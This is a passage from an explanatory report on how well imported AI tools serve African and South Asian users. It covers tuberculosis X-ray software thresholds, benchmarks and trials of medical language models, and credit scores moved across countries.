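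The Chinese product InferRead had low specificity when tested in Zambia, where rates of both tuberculosis and HIV are high. *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.81 on 1,890 X-rays, nearly all from people with symptoms. At the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 90.3%, specificity was 39.2%, and the software flagged 1,234 of the 1,890 people. Among those with past tuberculosis, specificity was 18.9%, so the software would have sent about four out of five people in that group who did not have active tuberculosis for a sputum test. CAD4TB and qXR had done better on the same population, with AUCs of at least 0.85.

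The evidence on HIV is less consistent. In people with advanced HIV, tuberculosis can look unusual on an X-ray or not show up at all. In South Africa, AUCs were generally lower for people with HIV, but the difference was not statistically significant for any single product, and only 65 of the people with tuberculosis were known to have HIV. The seven-country comparison found a much clearer drop in performance, with CAD4TB's specificity at 46%.

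Kazemzadeh and colleagues compared a Google model with ten radiologists who read the same X-rays of 1,827 adults at three clinics in Lusaka.

| | Sensitivity, no HIV | Sensitivity, HIV | Specificity, no HIV | Specificity, HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model | 90% | 82% | 72% | 65% |
| Radiologists (average) | 83% | 66% | 83% | 80% |

Sensitivity was 17 percentage points lower in people with HIV for the radiologists and eight points lower for the model. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the X-rays themselves, and that even a model trained entirely on Zambians would be less sensitive in these patients. However, all ten radiologists worked in India and may have seen few patients with both diseases. A fairer test would use radiologists from Lusaka.

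Google's team also set a threshold on one group of local patients and tested it on another. They chose the threshold from a pilot of 493 people in Zambia, aiming for WHO's target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In the main study, the model reached 87% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The radiologists averaged 76% and 82%, and none reached 90% sensitivity. A second threshold, meant to imitate the radiologists, gave 78% and 82%, which is a good result for a clinic with no radiologist.

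### Separate thresholds for men and women, young and old

If the same score means different things in different people, a programme could use several thresholds. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) tried this in Uganda in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. They put up tents near clinics, markets and transport hubs around Kampala, X-rayed 52,835 people aged 15 and over, and scored the images with qXR. For most of the study, they asked everyone who scored at least 0.1 for sputum. Of 7,219 people with a valid result, 382 had tuberculosis.

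Men were four times as likely as women to have tuberculosis. People over 40 had it about as often as younger people but were nearly three times as likely to have an abnormal X-ray. A score of 0.6 was therefore more likely to mean tuberculosis in a young man than in an older woman. For each group, Sung and colleagues looked for the score at which about one in 50 tests would be positive.

| | Aged 15–39 | Aged 40 and over |
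|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Women | 0.52 | 0.89 |

With these four thresholds, the software found 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 that flagged the same share of healthy people. That is 19 more patients found for every 1,000 with tuberculosis, with almost no extra work, since staff already ask people's age. The gain was barely statistically significant (P = .046), and a version with lower thresholds had a gain of 1.6 percentage points that was not significant.

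The gain also puts older women at a disadvantage. Their threshold rises from 0.65 to 0.89, so the software must miss at least as many ill women in this group as before, and probably more. The seven-country researchers instead set thresholds to give every group a sensitivity of 90%. Women had lower sensitivity than men at the shared threshold, so this rule lowered the threshold for women. Even with better measurements, a programme would still have to choose between finding the most cases for a given number of tests and giving ill women the same chance of detection as ill men.

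The Ugandan study also tested the maker's recommended threshold of 0.5, where sensitivity was 79.1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9%, with a specificity of 83.6%. WHO (2025) has since updated its targets for screening tests. Sung and colleagues give the minimum for the high-sensitivity type as 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, which a threshold close to 0.1 could meet.

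This depends on Sung and colleagues' assumption that one in 1,000 people who scored below 0.1 had tuberculosis. These people made up 83% of the total, and none of them gave sputum. If the true rate was three in 1,000, the estimated rate for Uganda as a whole, sensitivity at 0.1 was 74.5% and the AUC was 0.83 instead of 0.92. A rate of three in 1,000 is probably too high for people with clear X-rays, but a few hundred sputum tests among low scorers could not rule it out.

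### How a programme in Manila chose its threshold

In its toolkit, WHO asks programmes to do a research study before choosing a threshold, but many have neither the staff nor the time. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, which the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières used with an X-ray truck in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila. The Philippines is outside South Asia and Africa, but the method needs only old X-rays and a record of test results.

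Before the software arrived, radiologists at the truck had read 641 X-rays and sent 224 people, or 35%, for a sputum test. The team ran CAD4TB on the same 641 images and ranked them by score. The 224th highest score was 27.03 out of 100, so a threshold of 27 would refer as many people as the radiologists had. The team started at 25 to be cautious. It did not need laboratory results for this step, but without them it could not tell how many cases the threshold would miss.

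The laboratory could handle 30 of these samples a day, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of the people screened, more than the laboratory could take, so the team raised the threshold to 28 in November 2022. Eight months later they examined the results near the cut-off and found that only seven of 473 samples from people who scored between 28 and 31 had tested positive. They then raised the threshold to 32. On the data so far, this change would have saved 402 tests and missed seven of 340 cases. Finding those seven had taken an average of 57 tests per case, compared with between five and six for scores above 32.

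By October 2023 the programme had screened 14,739 people and found 633 with tuberculosis. The maker's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases in the earlier analysis, or 25.9%. The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, which appears to count only the additional cases missed by raising the threshold from 50 to 60. The true number of missed cases is higher at any of these thresholds, because people who scored below 28 usually gave sputum only if they had symptoms.

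Some staff disliked raising the threshold because it meant knowingly missing some people with TB. Interviews suggested that they came to accept it after seeing the figures for each band of scores. If the threshold is too low, more people can need tests than a programme can handle. This had already happened in Nigeria, in the trial phase that *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* describes, where a CAD4TB threshold of 40 flagged 41% of people. Including people referred for a cough, an average of 96 people a day needed a test, but the programme's two machines could do only 32. Over a third of the samples went to other laboratories or waited more than 48 hours.

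Programmes and researchers have arrived at very different thresholds for version 7 of CAD4TB:

| Source of the threshold | Aim | Threshold out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | General recommendation | 60 |
| An earlier evaluation that Qin and colleagues cite | 90% sensitivity | 50 |
| Clinic patients with a long cough, seven countries | 90% sensitivity | 36 |
| Truck in Manila, from July 2023 | Few missed cases within the laboratory's limits | 32 |
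| South African survey | 90% sensitivity | 3 |

At the published threshold of 50, the South African survey would have found 64% of the people with tuberculosis. At a threshold of 36, it would have found between 66% and 81%, whereas the seven-country study found 93.3% among its South African patients at that threshold. Those clinic patients had all been coughing for at least two weeks. In the survey, 57% of the people with tuberculosis reported no symptoms, and their X-rays were presumably closer to normal. A threshold set at a clinic may therefore fail in a screening survey, even in the same city.

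### When the software changes

A threshold that suits local people can become unsuitable when the maker updates the software. Suppose the clinic with 1,000 visitors uses a threshold of 40 out of 100, and an update halves every score. The AUC stays the same, so the maker can truthfully report that the software ranks patients as well as before. But if the clinic keeps its threshold at 40, the software flags only people who would have scored 80 or more on the old version. If that matches the higher threshold described earlier, the clinic now misses 30 patients instead of 10.

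Staff could easily mistake this for an improvement, because they would send 160 people for sputum tests instead of 360, and a larger share of the tests would be positive. They would find the missed cases only by testing people the software had cleared. Setting the threshold to 20 would fix the problem.

Real updates are less tidy than the example, but this kind of shift does happen. Experts told the Manila team that version 7 of CAD4TB would probably need a lower threshold than version 6 for screening. A programme that upgraded and kept its old threshold would then miss more people. Carnimeo and colleagues also cite a warning from Fehr and colleagues about carrying a threshold from one version to the next. Qin and colleagues found that thresholds differed notably between versions of the same product.

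New versions of the software come out faster than researchers publish studies of them. WHO based its 2021 recommendation on version 2 of qXR. The South African researchers tested version 3, the Ugandan team used version 3.2, and the seven-country comparison used version 4. A programme that installs the current version will seldom find a published threshold for it, even one from another country.

WHO (2024) asks, in a draft specification for makers who want its approval, for a table of every software version used to produce the evidence, with the reason for each change. Makers who rely on tests of an earlier version must explain why the results still hold. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review of the field, calls for programmes to record which version they are running and to check the software again after any substantial update.

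The Manila method is an inexpensive way to begin that check. A programme can run the new version on a few hundred old X-rays it has kept, rank the scores, and find the threshold at which it would refer the same number of people as before. If the update only stretched or shifted the scale, the new threshold restores the old performance exactly. If the update also changed which patients score highest, the programme will need X-rays from people whose sputum results it knows, including some whom the old version cleared.

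## Do medical language models serve African and South Asian patients as well?

Researchers can check tuberculosis software's X-ray scores against laboratory tests for the disease. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes answers to questions from doctors and patients, and often no test can settle whether an answer was good. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, including much of the public internet. The companies with the most capable models disclose little about the text, so buyers can't tell how many Nigerian or Pakistani patients it covers.

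An answer that is right in Boston can also be wrong in Lagos, where the patient may speak another language, the most likely cause of a fever may be different, the recommended drug may not be sold, and the national guidelines may call for a different treatment. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) reports that some African communities vaccinate children against the virus that causes cervical cancer earlier or later than elsewhere because vaccines are hard to deliver, and that cancer patients often see a doctor much later than in Western countries.

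One advantage of language models over image and risk models is that a clinic can add national guidelines to the instructions sent with every question, without retraining the model.

### Exam questions from African medical schools

Olatunji and colleagues built AfriMed-QA, a set of 15,275 medical questions in English, to test language models on African medicine. Its 621 contributors came from more than 60 medical schools. The paper lists 16 countries, of which 13 are in Africa and the others are the Philippines, the United States and Australia. Asiedu (2025), in a Google Research summary also titled *AfriMed-QA*, gives 12 countries in one place and 16 in another. Nigeria supplied half of the questions.

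About 10,000 of the questions are ones a patient might ask. Contributors wrote them in response to short descriptions of an illness, so nobody had to reveal their own. Another 3,910 are multiple-choice exam questions from professors in Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Malawi and South Africa. The researchers tested 30 models and compared their scores on the professors' questions with those on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam.

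| Model | US questions | African questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 79.3% | −8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 77.7% | −5.6 |
| Llama 3 405B | 80.7% | 76.3% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 75.7% | −4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5% | 56.3% | −1.2 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 58.6% | 66.6% | +8.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.8% | 17.3% | −15.6 |

GPT-4o, the most accurate model, was wrong on 21% of the African questions and 12% of the American ones. Most models had a smaller gap. Of the 29 with both scores, 21 did worse on the African questions and eight did better, and the median change was a drop of 1.6 points. Gemma scored worse than guessing would, which suggests that part of its drop came from answers the scoring software couldn't read. Olatunji and colleagues had that problem with several models.

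Small models, which a clinic could run offline on its own computer, mostly scored between 40% and 60%. Models specialised in medicine did worse than general ones of similar size.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table. The gap widened as OpenAI's models improved, from 1.2 points for GPT-3.5 to 4.2 for GPT-4 and 8.9 for GPT-4o. One possible reason is that the later models may have been trained on some of the American questions, which had been public for years, while the African questions were new.

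Later models have done better on the African questions. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists ten scores on the multiple-choice part of AfriMed-QA, ranging from 67.2% to 85.7%. But this doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, because American scores may have risen just as much. The African questions have also lost some of their value as a test because, according to Asiedu, Google used AfriMed-QA to help train its medical model MedGemma, and any other developer can do the same. A fair test of the models of 2026 would need new questions from the same medical schools, kept private until the models had answered them.

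### Harder questions or missing local knowledge?

Olatunji and colleagues suggest the gap may come from training on mostly Western data. The African questions could also be harder. Most of them offer five answers and the American ones offer four, which makes a lucky guess less likely. But the extra option explains very little of GPT-4o's loss, because a model that could answer the same share of questions in both sets and picked at random on the rest would lose less than one point.

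The subjects of the questions probably matter more than a lack of African knowledge. GPT-4o answered 87% of the Kenyan questions correctly, almost the same as its American score. It scored 85% on the Malawian questions and 82% on the Ghanaian ones, but only 73% on the Nigerian and 70% on the South African. All 54 South African questions were about children's medicine, in which the models were generally weak. The Nigerian set had 286 questions on children's medicine and 243 on pathology, where the models were also weak. The Kenyan set had only 22 on children's medicine and none on pathology. If a lack of African knowledge were the main problem, GPT-4o should have scored lower on the Kenyan questions.

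Two other results support this. The models did better on questions that mentioned an African place than on those that didn't, although trainees wrote most of the questions that mentioned one and may have set easier questions. Clinicians rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.72 overall and 4.76 on questions that called for local expertise, while human answers averaged 4.63 and 4.59.

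The public's ratings of answers to patients' questions are less reassuring. Most models scored above 4 out of 5 for relevance, but none reached 2 for reflecting the African context. Some of the questions needed little local context, though. One asked which foods to avoid with a stomach ulcer, and the advice to avoid chilli peppers is much the same anywhere.

The difficulty and subjects of the questions probably explain more of the gap than the models' lack of local knowledge does. Researchers could check this by giving both sets of questions to doctors in Africa and the United States. If both groups do worse on the African set, its questions are harder.

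### Bitter leaf for malaria

Unlike an exam question, a request for medical advice may have no answer that doctors and patients agree on. In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether medical language models take account of African herbal medicine. Their opening example is a person in Nigeria asking a chatbot how to treat malaria. One reply gives generic medical advice, which they describe as medically accurate but not informed by the local context. The other, which they call culturally adapted, mentions bitter leaf, a widely used local remedy.

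The researchers collected more than 100 herbal remedies from ten African countries and tested five openly available medical models. In one task, three of the models were given descriptions of patients that could end with either a herbal remedy or a conventional drug. Without further guidance, the models rated the drug as the more likely ending in about 73% to 80% of pairs. Telling a model to take on a role lowered this to about 63% for one model but strengthened another's preference for drugs.

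Whether that preference is a fault depends on whether the remedy works as well as the drug. Nimo and colleagues kept only remedies for which published research reported comparable results, but they acknowledge that the two may not always be equivalent. Malaria is a poor example for their argument, because it can kill within days and the standard treatment is a combination of drugs based on artemisinin. A chatbot that led someone to take bitter leaf instead could do serious harm. The chatbot would be more useful if it asked whether the patient had already taken a herbal remedy and then explained where to get a malaria test.

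In the other task, the models chose from two herbs and two drugs, and the right answer was always a herb. With full details of the patient, all five picked the right herb about half the time, compared with 25% to 39% of the time with no details. But the detailed question asked for a herbal plant, which largely ruled out the drugs. One of the models, BioMistral, chose the right herb 49.5% of the time and the wrong one 48.7%, so it apparently used the question's wording to choose a herb but couldn't tell which of the two was right.

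*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) cites these results as evidence that models recommend Western treatments where local health systems would prescribe something else. This overstates the results, because Nimo and colleagues took their correct answers from research papers, not from what African clinics prescribe. The same paper describes workshops in Latin America where patients and health workers said that suitable advice depends on money, distance and local services as well as culture. Whether patients can afford the drugs a model recommends is a more practical concern than how it rates herbal remedies.

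### Questions in local languages

India is better represented than Africa in English-language medical exam questions. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe MedMCQA, one of the largest collections of these questions, as mainly Indian in its clinical context. MedMCQA has 193,155 questions, about 15 times as many as MedQA.

This is of limited help to a patient who asks in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu. In *Better to Ask in English* (2023), Jin and colleagues tested language models on health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and found that the answers were worse outside English. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is a reason to test current ones in South Asian languages but doesn't show how well they perform.

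A more recent comparison comes from Rwanda, where community health workers with limited training provide much of the everyday care. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 of these workers to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses accepted 5,609 of the questions. Five models and a group of Rwandan doctors and nurses answered them. Experts rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures, each from 1 to 5.

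In English, Google's Gemini 2 averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. All five models scored higher than the local clinicians on every measure, and Gemini led them by an average of 0.83 points. In Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored 0.15 points lower on average but still beat the clinicians. The fifth, the medical model Meditron, produced unusable text. The experts rated different questions in the two languages, which could explain some of the 0.15-point drop.

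The raters seem to have preferred longer answers. The clinicians' brief answers scored well for leaving out irrelevant material but badly for omitting important information. A doctor on the phone to a health worker could supply a missing detail when asked. The study also compared only written advice and involved no treatment, so it can't show whether patients would have recovered sooner.

Each of the model's answers cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a doctor's and $3.80 for a nurse's. Rutunda and colleagues think the clinicians' fees were unusually high, but even if doctors were paid a tenth as much, their answers would cost over 100 times as much as the model's.

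### Voices and accents in the clinic

The Rwandan health workers spoke their questions, and software transcribed the recordings. Linguists then corrected the transcripts against the recordings before the models answered. A health worker in a village would have no linguist to correct the transcripts, so the models might do worse in practice.

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its *word error rate*:

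word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If a nurse dictates 20 words and the software gets one wrong, the error rate is 5%, whether the software dropped "the" or turned a dose of 15 milligrams into 50. A clinic therefore needs to separately check for errors in drug names, doses and words such as "no".

Accent can affect all of these. AfriSpeech-200, a collection that Olatunji and other researchers published in 2023, contains about 200 hours of English in African accents, including clinical speech, for training and testing this kind of software. A clinic in Karachi or Kampala could run a smaller test by having its staff read a few hundred typical notes aloud. They should record in the consulting room, with its usual noise, because recordings made in a quiet office would probably understate the error rate.

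### Pakistani physicians with and without GPT-4o

The Pakistani evidence concerns doctors who use a model, not the model's own answers. Researchers trained licensed physicians to use AI, then randomly assigned them to diagnose written cases with either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4o. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies at least ten hours of training. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that 58 physicians took part. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those without it. An earlier preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, lists 60 participants.

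The 28-point gain is much larger than the gain in a similar American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. There, the typical score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The Pakistani physicians had training and a newer model. The Pakistani group without the model also scored far lower than the American one, which left more room for improvement.

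Neither trial shows whether the models are as accurate for Pakistani patients as for American ones. A written case also lists the symptoms, whereas in a clinic someone has to ask about them.

### Better notes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship but isn't a doctor. In 2025 Penda introduced a version of AI Consult, a tool that sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o in the background during each visit. The tool shows a green mark if the model finds no problems, a yellow one if it returns advice, and a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Penda wrote Kenyan guidelines and its own rules into the model's instructions.

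*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers who had the tool with colleagues who didn't, over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI. Independent physicians read notes from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. The paper's other figures imply that, without it, about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and over half involved a treatment error. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

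Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later randomised trial at all 16 clinics in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to use Penda's electronic records with or without AI Consult. Experts then judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days of a visit.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
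| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups of officers worked in different mixes of clinics. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, at most about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

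Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan in an officer's notes appropriate when the officer had the tool. However, the trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or in how they treated high blood pressure. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%, which limited how much it could help.

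A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led to a child's referral to a specialist. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. The child may need surgery. A count of failures within 14 days could miss a benefit like this, because an illness that needs surgery may not get noticeably worse in that time.

Penda also had less room to improve than a typical clinic. Before it used any AI, a system of fixed reminders, together with other efforts to improve care, had raised its staff's adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. Clinics without such a system might gain more from a language model, or they might get much of the same benefit from fixed reminders.

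### Doctors who examined the same patients

The Nairobi reviewers read what the officers had written, so a tool that improves the writing can make care look better than it is. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested for this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

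After seeing the model's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, and they said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that rate by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine but included more tests of no use to the patient.

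Academic doctors judged the same plans from the written records for 59 patients, chosen mostly because the physicians had seen serious problems or large changes in the plans. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the model's advice changed the share of plans with each fault.

| | Academic doctors, from the records | Physicians who had examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
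| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have doubted that the patients they had met would keep up the treatment.

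Laboratory tests provided an objective check. With the model's advice, the workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests (down from 52 to 48 per 100 patients) but more unnecessary anaemia tests (up from 8 to 13). About 11 in every 100 patients had anaemia, and the workers left about 10 of those 11 untested with or without the model's advice, while the physicians missed just as many.

The model's advice could draw only on what the health workers had noticed and written down, so Abaluck and colleagues also gave it the symptoms the physicians had recorded. Its advice improved, but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'.

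## Do credit scores and identity checks built elsewhere work for African and South Asian customers?

Lenders have better outcome data than most hospitals because they learn within months whether a borrower repaid, without needing a laboratory or a panel of doctors. They usually keep this data private. No published study appears to have tested how well a credit model trained in the United States, Western Europe or China predicts repayment in South Asia or Africa. The closest tests used one shared model for three neighbouring European countries, moved models between Nigeria and Ghana, or predicted something other than repayment. Many banks also use face matching to check who is opening an account. The US government has published large laboratory tests of this technology, but banks have published very little about how well it works on their own customers.

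### How lenders build a credit score

Developers start with past borrowers and sort them into "good" and "bad" by whether they repaid. For each fact on record, such as whether the borrower owns a home, they calculate a *weight of evidence*:

weight of evidence = ln(share of good borrowers with this answer / share of bad borrowers with this answer)

Suppose 70% of good borrowers own their homes, against 40% of bad ones. Owning a home then has a weight of ln(0.70 / 0.40) = 0.56, and renting has a weight of ln(0.30 / 0.60) = −0.69. Logistic regression, a standard method, multiplies each weight by a coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients are chosen so that two facts with the same information don't count twice. The method then converts the total into a probability of default.

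Suppose a lender takes this score to a rural district where 95% of both good and bad borrowers live in a family house. The true weight of home ownership there is ln(0.95 / 0.95) = 0, but the imported score still gives renters fewer points.

Past repayment is usually more informative than housing. Snyder (2024), in *Essays on Credit Scoring and Credit Risk Data*, surveyed lenders in 19 countries, who on average rated a customer's record with their own institution as their most predictive data. A lender has no such record for a new customer, so it turns to a credit bureau, which collects repayment records from many lenders. In much of Africa and South Asia, the bureau may have no record of that customer either.

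*Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes the problem in Kenya, where Mwesigwa spent nine months of 2025 among Nairobi's lenders and credit-scoring companies. According to a draft report for the World Bank, only 40% of Kenya's small and medium-sized businesses appear in traditional credit bureau data. A government official said that almost 17 million Kenyans work informally and 3.5 million formally, so most workers have no payslip to show a lender. Phone numbers are also unreliable identifiers, because phone companies resell numbers that have gone unused. One number may have had six or seven owners, so a lender could attribute one owner's debts to another.

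Imported assumptions about income, even sensible ones, can also fail when loans are very small. One start-up, which the researchers call Moonshot, assumed in its first model that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would repay loans of about four dollars. Only about 20% of the loans were repaid. The company believed these customers borrowed from five or six lenders at once and didn't mind a small late penalty. This account is one employee's recollection of an early experiment.

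The definition of default also differs between products. A European store card issuer might consider a customer in default after two months of missed payments, while a company that lends phone credit in West Africa waits six months. Kenya's government makes loans that fall due after 14 days.

### Two reliable borrowers, one with no record

A *thin file* is a credit record with too little history to score reliably. Suppose two-thirds of a lender's applicants are reliable and default on 5% of their loans, and the other third are unreliable and default on 50%. The average default rate is 20%. Asha and Ruth are both reliable, but Asha has ten repaid loans on record and Ruth has none.

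The lender can apply Bayes's theorem to Asha's history. A reliable person repays ten loans in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, while an unreliable person does so with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. Asha is therefore almost certainly reliable, so her predicted risk is 5%. The lender knows nothing about Ruth, so it assigns her the average risk. The table also shows two other records that a reliable person could have.

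| What the bureau shows | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Ten loans, all repaid | 5.0% |
| Ten loans, one default | 5.7% |
| Nothing | 20.0% |
| One default and nothing else | 42.5% |

If the lender recovers nothing from people who default, it needs to charge Asha 5.3% and Ruth 25% to break even on their loans. If it refuses everyone above 15%, Ruth gets no loan and no chance to build a record.

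Of all the applicants with no record, 20% default, so the model is perfectly calibrated for them and Ruth's score isn't a mistake in the usual sense. A tester who checked calibration would find no fault, even though two-thirds of the people the lender refused were as reliable as Asha.

The last row matters in Kenya, where the bureaus quickly filled with reports of unpaid debts. Mwesigwa and colleagues write that lenders had reported over 2.6 million people by 2020, about 15% of whom owed less than two dollars. A reliable borrower who defaults on one loan in ten should score nearly as well as Asha, but if the bureau records only the default, they look like one of the worst risks in the country.

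Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) that credit scores in the United States were 5–10% less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers, mostly because their files contained less information. Changing the model did little to help. They estimated that making the scores equally precise across groups would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approval rates between disadvantaged groups and others. Nobody has published the same calculation for an African or South Asian country. If the American result holds there, a lender that retrains an imported model on the same thin files will gain little, and will need new information about people like Ruth.

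### What happens when a credit model crosses a border

*Credit Scoring in the Context of the European Integration*, by Andreeva, Ansell and Crook of the University of Edinburgh, is the largest test of one score for several countries. They used about 312,000 applications for the same retail card in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. They built one model for all three countries and one for each, using 16 facts that every country collected, and then added the other locally available facts to the national models. The table shows each model's AUC on customers whose data was not used to build it.

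| Model | Belgium | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all three countries | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.731 |
| National model, same 16 facts | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| National model, all local facts | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

Using the shared model instead of a national one reduced predictive performance by at most 0.008. Leaving out local facts reduced it much more, by up to 0.050 in Germany, where the full model added 23 facts, eight of them from a credit bureau. Andreeva and colleagues point out that scores that add up weighted facts are known to rank people in nearly the same order even when the weights are quite different. Married people and older people were also better credit risks in all three countries.

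This is weak evidence that an imported score would work for a lender in Dhaka or Lagos. The study trained the shared model on customers from all three countries, so it didn't test the model on a country outside the training data. The three countries are also rich neighbours, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold even for Ireland and Italy. An earlier European score, from 1997, did worse than national ones.

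Two lenders with equally accurate models could also turn away different people, a difference that AUCs don't show. When the researchers set both Belgian models to refuse the same number of people, the models gave different decisions for 7.7% of applicants. People whom only the national model accepted were younger and more often self-employed or living with their parents. The shared model was more likely to accept divorced people and those renting a flat.

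*Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation in Credit Risk Problems* (Καϊκτζόγλου, 2022), a Greek master's thesis, comes closer to the question. It used records from Channel VAS, a company that advances phone credit to prepaid customers, where the author had worked. The records covered about 800,000 customers in Nigeria and a similar number in Ghana. The thesis trained models on one country and tested them on the other, but did not specify which was which. Models trained and tested in the same country had AUCs of 0.728 and 0.768.

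Reweighting the first country's customers to resemble the second's, which requires no local repayment data, raised the AUC by about 1% in three of eight customer groups and brought no useful improvement in the other five. Adding a few customers from the second country whose repayment outcomes were known raised the AUC by 1–10% in seven of the eight groups.

That second result looks too good. The thesis gives the share of local customers added as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another. At the lower figure, about 375 local customers would have been added, only eight or so of whom had defaulted. A model could probably learn little from one defaulter per group, so chance may explain some of the gain. The two countries also had the same lender, product and definition of default, which should make this one of the easiest transfers for a credit model, and neither population was data-rich.

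Companies launch scores in countries where they have no repayment data. Speakman's *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring* describes a method for doing this that IBM's African laboratory developed. The lender knows how all phone customers behave in both countries, and which customers in the first country chose to borrow and repaid. It uses this data to estimate who will choose to borrow in the second country and how they will repay. The method assumes that similar people will make similar choices in both places. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that Speakman's team used another country's data to launch a phone-based loan in East Africa, but the launch doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost when it was moved between countries.

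Lenders face a milder version of the problem whenever they launch a new product at home. Suryanto, Mahidadia and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Risk Modeling Using Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation*, moved American models from debt-consolidation loans to small-business loans and from credit cards to car loans. Adapting the models to the new product improved them only slightly.

### Phone habits that mean different things

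Models that use phone records seem to work poorly outside the country where they were built, although the best tests did not involve predicting loan repayment. *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data* (Blumenstock, 2018) used two months of calls, texts and other phone activity to predict the wealth of 856 phone owners in Rwanda and 1,234 male heads of household in Afghanistan. It measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in wealth that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect.

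| Where the model learned | R² in Rwanda | R² in Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Afghanistan | 0.07 | Similar to 0.33 |

Each model was fairly useful in its own country but almost useless in the other. Blumenstock suggests that one reason is a difference in how people use missed calls. In many countries people ring and hang up before the other person answers, as a request to be called back, and the person who receives these calls is often the richer of the two. Where nobody has this custom, receiving missed calls isn't a sign of wealth. Part of the drop in performance may also reflect who was in each survey, since the Rwandans came from every district and the Afghans were all men from two provinces.

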